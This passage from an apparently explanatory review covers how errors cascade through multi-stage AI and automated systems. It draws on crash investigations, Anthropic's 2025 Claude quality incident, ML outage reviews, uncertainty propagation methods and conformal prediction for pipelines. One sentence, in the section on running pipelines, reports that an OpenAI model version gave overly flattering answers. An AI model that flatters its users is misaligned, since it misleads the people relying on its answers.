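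Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects, because a system can work as designed and still be inadequate for the situation. He also argues that the mapping error is no excuse, since any map will contain errors. The car had recent data suggesting that it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, so he thinks it should have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

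Koopman and Exponent also disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the car's lane, would have prevented contact. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the other car hit her. But that happened 2.9 seconds before the second impact, which left about two seconds to react. On these figures, Koopman is right that the car could physically have stopped in time, though it would have had to brake for an accident in the next lane before she entered its own.

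About 4.8 seconds before impact, the software predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them. It compared each path with the taxi's own route but did not compare the two paths with each other. Testing each predicted path against what happened would not have revealed this gap.

According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the collision detector could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

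### Driver monitoring in two Ford crashes

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns cars whose drivers are supposed to supervise the automation. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

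These cars have a camera that estimates where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, a timer triggers an alert. Even if the camera measures gaze correctly, the later steps can still produce the wrong result. In Ford's design, a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away repeatedly, as the San Antonio driver did, without the system adding up the separate glances. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road. The NTSB found that this would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert.

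The cars' collision-avoidance systems at the time also probably could not have handled either situation, so the monitoring mattered most where those systems were weakest. The monitoring was not the only cause of the crashes. The NTSB also cites the Philadelphia driver's speeding and impairment from substance use, and alcohol may have contributed to the San Antonio crash by impairing the driver of the stationary car.

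### A repair that exposed another fault

The clearest recent case outside driving is the decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic found three overlapping faults, including the misrouted requests described earlier and another that began with a repair.

When Claude writes, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate sampling step picks one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that this step sometimes dropped the most probable token on one type of chip. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

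In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and workload. Without the workaround, those results could affect users' answers. Sculley and colleagues described similar entanglement between learned models, but here it occurred in ordinary code that processed the model's output.

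Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Recovery protects the final answer but makes the underlying fault harder to find from final answers alone. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The first fault began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The third fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English text.

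The misrouting also shows why an average failure rate can be misleading. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the errors clustered. Suppose a task needs 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted, the rate at the start of the incident. If the errors were independent, 33% of tasks would contain at least one. If every request in a task went to the same server, only 0.8% of tasks would be affected, but every request in those tasks would be misrouted. The actual routing was between these two cases. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

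Anthropic confirmed that the sampling bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so the cause is uncertain for that model, but it undid the change there as a precaution.

### Google's review of outages

Published investigations cover a small and unusual selection of failures. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews a longer series of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. Papasian and Underwood sorted the outages by whether machine learning was central and, separately, by whether they arose because the system was *distributed*, meaning that many computers shared the work. Machine learning was not central to most of the outages.

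McGlohon's *Demystifying ML in Production* reports that 30% of outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". These criteria are separate, so an outage could meet both or neither. The share of outages with some other cause could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many met both.

According to McGlohon, the usual causes include poorly tested software releases, overloaded servers, and unexpected interactions between systems. Two of Anthropic's three faults fit this pattern. A change in load balancing made the misrouting worse, and a code release exposed the sampling bug.

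When an ordinary software fault breaks part of a training pipeline and nobody notices, McGlohon writes, the system stops producing new models or produces bad ones, and users receive worse predictions. If the old model stays in use while the world changes, the result looks like drift, even though the cause was a software fault such as a broken data transfer.

The 30% figure may understate the role of machine learning, because a review of outages includes only failures that someone noticed. Underwood (2021) observes in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to detect an incident. A slow decline in quality might never be recorded as an outage. The review also classifies outages by cause, not by how many stages an error passed through. It comes from a single company and mostly from a time before language models were common in products.

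### Data cascades

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for areas such as health care, farming, lending and wildlife protection. The participants worked in or on projects in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They define a *data cascade* as a series of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm downstream. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

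| Source of the cascade | Share of participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A changing physical world | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts the wrong poaching sites because its data leave out most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Data collectors leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
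| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

Cascades from the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use. One reason is that developers often trained their models on clean data. Some models for detecting eye disease, for example, failed when images had specks of dust on them. Developers also tended to judge their data by the model's accuracy, which can look good if the test data have the same flaws as the training data.

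The poaching example shows how an error can go on to affect the data that a system later receives. The patrollers had few resources, so wrong predictions could have led them to concentrate on some areas while poachers moved to others. If the team then trained the model on what the patrols found, it would have learned more about the places it had already chosen. (The last step is an inference, and the paper does not report that it happened.)

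Some participants avoided cascades with simple precautions. One team studying marine life wrote a plan for its data in advance and took detailed field notes. A note of when the researchers stopped for lunch later helped them diagnose a problem and save much of the dataset.

Sambasivan and colleagues' figure of 92% is the share of people who reported experiencing at least one cascade, not the share of AI projects that failed or of data errors that spread. If 22% of projects had a cascade, about 92% of people who had worked on ten projects would have seen at least one. The researchers also recruited participants partly through professional networks and asked them directly about the effects of poor data, so people who had seen such problems may have been more likely to take part.

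Most of these cascades also differ from the errors in the driving cases because they begin with people, equipment and organisations, and reach the model through its training data or live inputs. They are good evidence that upstream problems can go unnoticed for years, but they provide little information about how often one model's wrong output misleads another.

### How engineers keep pipelines running

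Interviews with engineers by Shankar and colleagues suggested that running models in production needs more human work than developing them. The researchers had expected it to need less. The engineers release a change to a small share of users first and review the results by hand before extending it. They maintain several sets of test data, take turns on call, and write rules that block obviously wrong outputs.

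These precautions also cause problems. Monitoring systems can send so many alerts that engineers stop taking them seriously. Filters, checks and data transformations accumulate into what engineers call a "pipeline jungle", which is hard to manage. Regular retraining helps a model keep up with changing data, but if the model retrains on a faulty batch, all its later predictions become unreliable, even after the live data return to normal.

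Gradual releases can also miss problems that involve several models. Murphy and Underwood note in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that models running at the same time can influence one another, so engineers have no stable baseline for comparison. A model's behaviour also depends on what users do, so a reliable test may take longer than the release schedule allows.

Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor their models' performance in production. Teams that rely on user feedback learn about the final output, but not about the components that produced it. User feedback can also be misleading. OpenAI once released a version of its model that gave overly flattering answers, and short-term user approval was one of several contributing factors.

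### Why there is no known rate of cascading failure

These records show that errors pass between stages in real systems and sometimes cause serious harm. How often this happens is unclear, because the published records rarely include both the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail.

A single accident gives a very uncertain rate, even when the number of miles driven is known. The collision in San Francisco was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, in more than five million miles of driving. If the true rate stayed constant, one event in five million miles is compatible with rates from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. This range is for all pedestrian injuries, and the rate of injuries that involve a chain of errors is even more uncertain.

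Accident investigations also start from the harm and work backwards. If an upstream stage makes a mistake in 1% of a million runs, and 2% of those mistakes lead to a bad outcome, there would be 10,000 mistakes and 200 bad outcomes. Investigators who examined all 200 would find an upstream mistake every time, but they would not see the 9,800 mistakes that did no harm. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but there is no count of how often the software discarded an object's history on those trips without consequence.

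The NTSB concluded that the US regulator's crash data are probably not comprehensive, so a company with few reported crashes may simply be detecting fewer of them. It found that no federal rule requires cars to record data about partial automation. One set of data from the San Antonio car ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. Ford's system for sending data from its cars did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as whether the airbags had opened. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information.

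To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary runs, including successful ones. For each run, they would need every stage's input, output, stated confidence and software version. A hosted model's name alone does not identify its version. People would then have to determine the correct output at each interface, which is often the most expensive part.

With such data, researchers could start from upstream mistakes and count how many were followed by bad outcomes. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, so researchers would also need to compare them with similar runs in which the upstream stage was right. The error propagation rate described earlier makes this comparison.

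The sample would have to be large. In the invented example, 1,000 upstream mistakes would produce about 20 bad outcomes, which would put the true share between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Finding 1,000 mistakes at random would require checking about 100,000 runs. Researchers could reduce the work by checking more of the runs where a stage had low confidence, as long as they recorded each run's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly. They would still need to check some confident runs, because an overconfident stage can make mistakes in them too.

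## Passing uncertainty from stage to stage

Passing on uncertainty along with point estimates can remedy the overconfidence that point estimates cause, but the next stage must then convert uncertainty about its input into uncertainty about its output. The computation this takes ranges from a few multiplications to hundreds of runs of the rest of the pipeline, depending on the method.

### Linear propagation

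For stages that output numbers, the cheapest method treats the next stage as a straight line near the estimate. A *covariance matrix* Σ describes the uncertainty of the inputs: its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries show how the errors vary together. A second matrix, the *Jacobian* J, holds the slopes, meaning how fast each output changes with each input. The covariance of the outputs is then approximately

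Σ_out = J Σ Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If the stage adds independent noise of its own, the covariance of that noise goes on top, and the total becomes the Σ of the next stage.

Suppose driving software estimates that a car is 20 metres ahead and that the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. A collision is 2 seconds away. Let both estimates have a standard deviation of 1, in their own units. The time is distance divided by speed, so its slopes are 1/10 = 0.1 for distance and −20/10² = −0.2 for speed. If the two errors are independent,

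Var(time) = 0.1² × 1 + (−0.2)² × 1 = 0.05

and the standard deviation is 0.22 seconds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula adds 2 × 0.1 × (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.02, and the standard deviation falls to 0.17 seconds. It falls because overestimating both distance and speed leaves their ratio nearly right.

The formula's result is accurate only if Σ is. If the errors are independent but the speed estimate's standard deviation is reported as 0.5 when it is really 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.14 seconds instead of 0.22. A 95% interval calculated from 0.14 contains the true time in only about 78% of cases.

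The method also fails where the function bends sharply. For example, a stage might output how far a pedestrian has stepped into the car's lane, which is zero for anyone outside the lane. Suppose the pedestrian's estimated position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

| Estimated position | Linear propagation | Correct mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m outside the lane | 0 ± 0 m | 0.15 ± 0.26 m |
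| 0.1 m inside the lane | 0.10 ± 0.50 m | 0.25 ± 0.33 m |

In the first row, the slope at the estimate is zero, so the linear method gives a 100% probability that the lane is clear, even though there is a 42% chance that the pedestrian is in it.

### Sampling

*Monte Carlo* propagation draws many possible values of the upstream output, runs the rest of the pipeline on each, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the results. It needs no derivatives and can handle nonlinear stages, thresholds and calls to outside programs.

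The drawback of sampling is the number of runs it needs. In *Uncertainty Propagation in Data Processing Systems*, Manousakis, Goiri and colleagues (2018) choose that number with a standard inequality. The chance that the sampled cumulative distribution is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2e^(−2nε²) for *n* samples. Getting every cumulative probability within 5 percentage points, with 99% certainty, therefore takes about 1,060 samples. The paper gives 53, which is the result if ε is not squared. With 53 samples, the margin at 99% certainty is about 22 points. Estimating a standard deviation takes fewer samples. For a roughly normal output, 100 samples give a typical error of 7%.

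If every stage draws ten new samples for each one it receives, the fourth stage has 10,000 outputs. Sending each sample through the whole chain once is usually better, because 1,000 samples then need only 1,000 runs of each stage, however long the chain is. This also preserves the dependence between stages. In the voice-search pipeline, the transcript reaches the answer writer both directly and through the retrieved pages. Separate draws for the two routes could pair a question about "screen painting" with pages about Munch, a combination the real pipeline would rarely produce.

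### Passing several candidates

Words and labels have no average, so a stage that outputs them has to pass on its uncertainty as a set of alternatives, which can be a ranked list with probabilities or random samples.

Suppose the recogniser passes on "screen painting" at 55% and "Scream painting" at 40%, and people search for the second ten times as often as the first. The search engine can multiply each probability by the query's relative frequency, which gives weights of 0.55 and 4.0, so "Scream painting" gets 88% of the total. This is valid only if the recogniser's figures reflect the sound alone. If they already account for how common each phrase is, the search engine counts that evidence twice.

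Neither form helps if the right answer is missing. In the captioning study, it was missing from the top ten captions for about a fifth of the images. Random samples can also miss it, since a candidate with a probability of 5% is absent from ten samples about 60% of the time.

In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), Finkel, Manning and Ng applied sampling to chains of language-annotation tools. They sampled a complete labelling from one tool, fed it to the next, and repeated this to find the most common final answer. They reported gains over passing on the single best labelling in two tasks: working out who did what to whom in a sentence, and deciding whether one text implies another. A single language model can now do either task, so these gains are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure still works for any chain whose stages can produce samples.

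### Propagation as a feature of data-processing software

Few programmers will derive slopes and sampling schemes for every step they write. Manousakis and colleagues developed UP-MapReduce, a version of Hadoop MapReduce meant to do this work for them. Hadoop MapReduce is a system that spreads large computations over many servers. In UP-MapReduce, the programmer marks which values are uncertain and chooses a type of propagation for each step. The software uses the linear method for smooth functions and sampling for the others, but if a function has known jumps, it samples only when the input's likely range crosses one.

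To test the accuracy, the researchers ran eight applications on synthetic data and compared the estimated errors with those from 10,000 runs of each complete application. The estimates were very close for six of them, including regression, clustering and a data filter. The other two, which decompose matrices, deviated noticeably when the input errors were large. Part of the reason is that UP-MapReduce handles each step separately and drops some of the covariances between them. (One equation in the paper also squares the slopes in the covariance term. That would remove the minus sign that narrowed the estimate in the collision example.)

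When the programmer supplied formulas for the slopes, run times rose by 6.0% on average and by 11.4% at most. Estimating the slopes numerically or using sampling instead increased run times much more on large inputs.

The extra work of propagating uncertainty can save time overall if it lets people use less data. In a search for a relation between age and number of friends in a social network, sampling 5% of the records cut the total run time by 51%, and the propagated error in the result was only 1.35%. In another application, which estimated internet delays across the United States from 68 measured locations, the error reached 92.8% at the lowest sampling rates, which users could not have seen from the point estimate alone.

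### Two physics pipelines

Slopes and samples both add uncertainty propagation to an existing stage. A machine-learning stage can instead take the uncertainty as an extra input and learn how to use it. Douglas, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions*, tested this on one network in a chain that reconstructs particle showers in a neutrino detector. The network takes fragments of showers and predicts which pairs belong together (the edges of a graph) and which fragment started each shower (a property of the nodes).

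The researchers added random noise to the inputs and trained 50 copies of the network that also received the size of the noise on each input. Another 50 copies received a constant instead. Including the noise size raised accuracy on edges from 84.6% to 86.4%, but on nodes only from 92.3% to 92.8%. The node task is easier, partly because the first fragment often has a recognisable cone shape.

Calibration did not improve on either task. This fits the earlier argument about training on real upstream outputs, because the copies without the extra input had also trained on noisy data. Their confidence therefore already allowed for the noise on average. The extra input let the other copies distinguish good inputs from poor ones, which made their predictions more decisive.

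The experiment probably overstates the method's benefit. The noise was synthetic, and the network received its exact scale, which a real upstream stage could only estimate. The researchers also set that scale at 10–30% of each input's true value. If the noise on a length has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the true length must lie between 6.7 and 20 centimetres, so a reading of 25 must be too high. Some of the gain may come from this unintended information about the true values.

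Péron and colleagues needed sampling to pass uncertainty through their particle-tracking pipeline. The Filter reduces roughly 100,000 possible links between marks to roughly 10,000, and a tiny change in a score can delete a link, an abrupt change that a slope can't describe. The second network's scores were also not normally distributed, so a mean and a variance would not have fully described them.

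Their finding that the second network inherits about half of its uncertainty should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, they calculated each link's inherited uncertainty using only the runs in which the link survived the Filter. A link that survived 47 of 100 runs and scored 0.99 each time would seem to have almost no inherited uncertainty, even though the Filter discarded it in the other 53. Second, they added the standard deviations of the inherited and remaining parts, whereas the law of total variance adds their variances. When the two parts are equal, this makes the total standard deviation 41% too large.

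The test of the final tracks avoids both problems because it ran the whole chain 100 times. The share of particles reconstructed varied by only about 0.05 percentage points, which Péron and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But that share is an average over many particles, so it can stay stable even if individual tracks change from run to run. With about 58,500 particles, the number used in their calibration test, the share would vary by only about 0.1 points even if chance determined separately, in every run, whether each particle was reconstructed.

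### When only a range is known

Sometimes nobody knows the distribution of a stage's errors, only the range of error rates that different studies have found. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) carried such a range through a simulated system that repairs software. A detector looks for vulnerable code, a fixer tries to repair what the detector finds, and the detector then checks the result.

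The detector's *recall* is the share of vulnerable samples that it finds. The researchers collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications, ranging from 0.07 to 1.00 with a mean of 0.74. If the fixer repairs a share *f* of the vulnerable code it receives, the whole system repairs a share of all vulnerable code equal to *f* times the recall. A fixer that repairs half of the vulnerable code it receives could repair from about 3% to 50% of all vulnerable code, and a perfect fixer from 7% to 100%.

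The second check adds a less obvious error. Take 1,000 vulnerable samples, a recall of 0.74 and a fixer that succeeds half the time:

1. The detector finds 740 samples and misses 260.
2. The fixer repairs 370 of the 740 and fails on the other 370.
3. The second check catches 274 of the failures and passes 96 as repaired.

The system now treats 466 samples as repaired when only 370 are, and 356 vulnerabilities have gone unnoticed instead of 260. These figures assume that the detector is as likely to miss a flaw it has already found as any other flaw. If failed repairs leave the flaws easy to detect, the detector would probably find them again and miss fewer than 96. It could miss more than 96 if the repairs merely disguise the flaws.

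Mezzi and colleagues also applied the range to AIBugHunter, a real tool whose two parts had only been tested separately. Its detector had a reported recall of 0.86 and its fixer a success rate of 0.44, so together they should repair about 38% of vulnerable samples. The simulation gave a range of 3% to 47%. The upper end must be due to chance in the simulation, since the system cannot repair more than its fixer's 44%. The lower end comes from assuming that this detector could be as bad as the worst in the literature, which is very cautious for a tool with its own test results, though its recall on unfamiliar code could well be below 0.86.

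Some of the paper's ranges are inconsistent. The lowest repair rate with a perfect fixer is 7%, which would leave 93% of the vulnerable code unrepaired, but the highest figure in the table of remaining vulnerabilities is 33%.

### Combining uncertainty across an agent's steps

An agent's steps consist of text and actions, so there is no covariance matrix to pass on. Researchers instead give each step an uncertainty score and combine the scores into one number for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the joint uncertainty of all the steps, and describes earlier methods that add the steps' scores, multiply their probabilities or keep only the least certain step.

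The usual test of an uncertainty score is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the runs, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps with a weighted root mean square:

U = √( (1/N) · Σ (W_i · U_i)² )

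Here U_i is the uncertainty of step *i*, based on its token probabilities, and W_i is a weight for how far the agent seems to have strayed. A language model measures how well the agent's work so far relates to the question, and how well each search result relates to the action that fetched it. A small statistical model trained on hand-labelled examples turns these measurements into weights. The table shows AUROC on three sets of questions, averaged over Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o.

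| Questions | Last step only | All steps, equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MMLU | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| StrategyQA | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Including the earlier steps added about 0.04 on average, and the weights added another 0.07. Using the raw distances as weights gave an average of 0.73 over all nine combinations, against 0.74 for the full method, so most of the gain from the weights did not need the hand-labelled examples. Much of SAUP's advantage may therefore come from detecting that an agent has gone off topic, which is useful but does not pass uncertainty from step to step.

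Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from an exact formula for the uncertainty of the decision y_t at step *t*, given the task *x*:

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x) + Σ I(y_t ; y_i | y_(i+1), …, y_(t−1), x)

H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the possible decisions are. The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The sum runs over those earlier decisions, and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. The formula splits uncertainty the same way as the law of total variance, but in a form that works for text.

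Calculating the second term exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might take. UProp instead samples ten runs with ten alternative decisions at every step, so each step requires about 100 decisions instead of one. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives at an earlier step differ from the decision the agent took. This estimate doesn't take the current decision into account, so UProp could assign a step a large inherited uncertainty even if the step did not depend on the previous one and the true mutual information was zero.

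On AgentBench's operating-system tasks, UProp reached an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven simpler methods. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. The simpler methods averaged their scores over all steps of the same samples, so these results don't show how much UProp improves on scoring the last step alone. Duan and colleagues also report that AUROC on the operating-system tasks fell by 0.053 on average when they removed inherited uncertainty from UProp. This drop probably overstates the value of inherited uncertainty, because UProp without it did worse than the best simpler method, which also leaves it out.

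Later evidence is less favourable. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on customer-service and tool-use tasks. On the customer-service tasks, the best of their SAUP-style methods had an average AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than guessing. Scoring only the last turn gave 0.53. The tasks lacked the labels and format that SAUP needs, so this was not a full replication. Simple combinations were also unreliable. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging the turns' probabilities gave 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228.

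Bouchard and Chauhan also compared what different kinds of score cost:

| Source of the score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The agent's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
| Agreement between actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Another model's view of whether the runs agree | Three more runs and three calls | 0.686 |

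The averages for token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement between actions are biased upward because they use the best of several variants in each setting, chosen after the results were known. The other two rows had only one variant each, so the comparison is unfair to them. On these figures, running the whole task three more times was little better than asking a single question at the end. Every score also came after the run had finished, too late to prevent a harmful action.

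### Dependence between an agent's steps

Multiplying the confidences of an agent's steps brings back the product rule and its assumption of independence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, work out how far dependence can move the result. Let *p* be a step's overall accuracy, *R* the share of runs with no mistake before that step, and ρ the correlation between getting the step right and having made no mistake so far. Among the runs that are still free of mistakes, the step's accuracy is

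q = p + ρ · √(p(1 − p)) · √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as mistake-free runs become rarer. With p = 0.95 and a correlation of only 0.1, accuracy among mistake-free runs is 95.7% when R is 90% and 99.4% when R is 20%. So a weak dependence that hardly matters in a short run can make the product much too low in a long one.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It was positive for both models they tested, and after the first few steps the product underestimated the share of mistake-free runs. In chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it could easily be due to chance. Estimating the correlation requires labelled runs, and mistake-free runs are scarce in the long tasks where the correlation matters most.

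If an agent's multiplied confidences are far too high, positive dependence cannot be the cause, and the first thing to check is the confidences themselves, which may often be wrong. Lin and colleagues found that, in runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did. They also found that pooling all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

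## Statistical guarantees for a whole pipeline

*Conformal prediction* can use a model's confidence figures even when they are inaccurate. It compares them with known answers on a sample of past cases, then makes each set of predictions large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. This works with any model, because a poor model gets larger sets. In a pipeline, the goal is a chosen rate of *joint coverage*, the share of cases in which every stage's set contains the truth.

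### A threshold from nine recordings

*Split conformal prediction*, the usual version, needs a calibration set that was not used in training. Suppose developers have nine recordings with correct transcripts and want the recogniser's prediction sets to reach 80% coverage (all figures here are invented).

1. They score each recording by one minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the *correct* transcript. A high score means that the recogniser had almost ruled out the truth.
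2. They sort the scores: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.62, 0.91.
3. With *n* scores and an allowed miss rate α, they take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.62.
4. For a new recording, the recogniser outputs every transcript with a score of at most 0.62, which means a probability of at least 38%.

If the recogniser gives "screen painting" 55% and "Scream painting" 40%, the set contains both.

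The guarantee holds because, if the new recording comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct transcript is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. The probability that it is one of the lowest eight, and so falls within the threshold, is 80%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and without tied scores it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth score, 0.91. A 95% target would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the set would have to include every possible transcript.

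The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of nine recordings can give much lower coverage. The standard deviation of the true coverage is about 12 percentage points with nine recordings, and about one point with 1,000 recordings and a 90% target.

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) computed intervals for the performance of 50 AI agents. The intervals had 80.4% coverage overall, almost exactly on target, but only 64.6% for the most volatile agents. Calibrating each group of agents separately raised coverage for the most volatile agents to 80.4%.

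### From one stage to three

The limits on a chain's error rate also apply to misses. If three stages each have 90% coverage, the guaranteed joint coverage is only 70%, because in the worst case the misses never coincide and the three 10% miss rates add up. If the misses are independent, the joint coverage is 72.9% (0.9³).

The *Bonferroni correction* fixes this by allowing each stage a lower miss rate. If three stages each have a miss rate of 3.3%, their joint coverage is at least 90%. Developers can divide the total allowed miss rate of 10% unequally among the stages, as long as they set the shares before they see the calibration scores.

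How wasteful this correction is depends on how much the stages' misses overlap. If the misses are independent, three stages at 96.7% have a joint coverage of 90.3%, just above the 90% target. If the misses always coincide, joint coverage is 96.7%, and the prediction sets are larger than they need to be. The correction also requires more calibration data. Three stages with a joint target of 90% need at least 29 cases, while a single stage with the same target needs nine.

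### One threshold on the largest score

Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, short for "pipeline-aware split conformal", avoids the division by calibrating a single number. For each calibration case, the method keeps only the largest of the stages' scores and finds one threshold *q* for these maxima. The largest score is at most *q* exactly when every score is at most *q*, so

P(all stages covered) = P(largest score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

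This is ordinary conformal prediction applied to the maximum, so its coverage is likewise at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. It needs no assumption about how the stages' misses overlap, because the maxima already reflect the overlap.

Here are invented scores for the whole voice-search pipeline on the same nine recordings:

| Recording | Recogniser | Search engine | Answer writer | Largest |
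|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

For joint coverage of 80%, the threshold is the eighth-smallest of the recordings' largest scores, 0.62. The Bonferroni correction would need each stage's score at position 10 × 0.933 = 9.33, rounded up to 10. There are only nine recordings, so its prediction sets would have to include everything.

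One drawback is that all stages share one threshold. The answer writer never scored above 0.33, so a threshold of 0.62 probably makes its sets larger than necessary. Developers can reduce this problem by first using separate data to put the stages' scores on a common scale. The method also requires every stage's scores for the same cases. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, notes that these may be impossible to get when stages come from different vendors or when only a pass-or-fail log survives, but recommends the single threshold wherever the scores are available.

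### What PASC's 96.4% measures

Kotte tested the method on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it one of 18 types. With 1,000 calibration sentences, 500 test sentences and a 90% target, the method's reported joint coverage was 96.4%, compared with 93.4% with the Bonferroni correction and 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% threshold.

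The theorem is sound, but it applies to correctness only if the scores are computed from the correct answers. In this experiment, all three scores are computed from the stages' own predictions. The first stage's score is one minus the probability of the tag it predicted for the least certain word. The second stage's score uses the top-ranked entry, and the third's uses the best-scoring type.

"Covered" here therefore means that every stage was confident enough. A recogniser that wrote "screen painting" with 95% confidence would score 0.05 and count as covered. The 96.4% is the share of sentences that the pipeline would accept, and any share of the outputs could be correct. Kotte says that the method cannot make a wrong pipeline right and that the guarantee is about acceptance, but the paper's general definition of a score includes the true answer.

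Even as acceptance rates, the figures don't fit the theorem well. At a 90% target, with 1,000 calibration sentences and no ties, the expected rate is at most 90.1%, and chance would rarely add more than about three points on 500 test sentences. Ties are the likely explanation. If many sentences share the threshold score, the rule has to accept all of them. The result was also 96.4% at a 95% target, with no variation across five resamplings, as would happen if the threshold stayed on the same tied value. Sound work can overshoot its target too. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports 95.6% coverage at a 90% target on one test, and notes that if the scores are continuous, the excess vanishes with more calibration data.

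At an 80% target, the rate was 76.6%. Ties can't explain this shortfall, because they only push the rate up. It could be chance, but two other results suggest that the test sentences differed from the calibration sentences. First, with a 95% target for the first stage alone, the rate was 90.6% on the original test sentences. When Kotte mixed the calibration and test sentences and split them at random 200 times, the rate averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which shows that the code works and that the original split was not like a random one. Second, a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares reached 83.4%, when it should have reached at least 90%.

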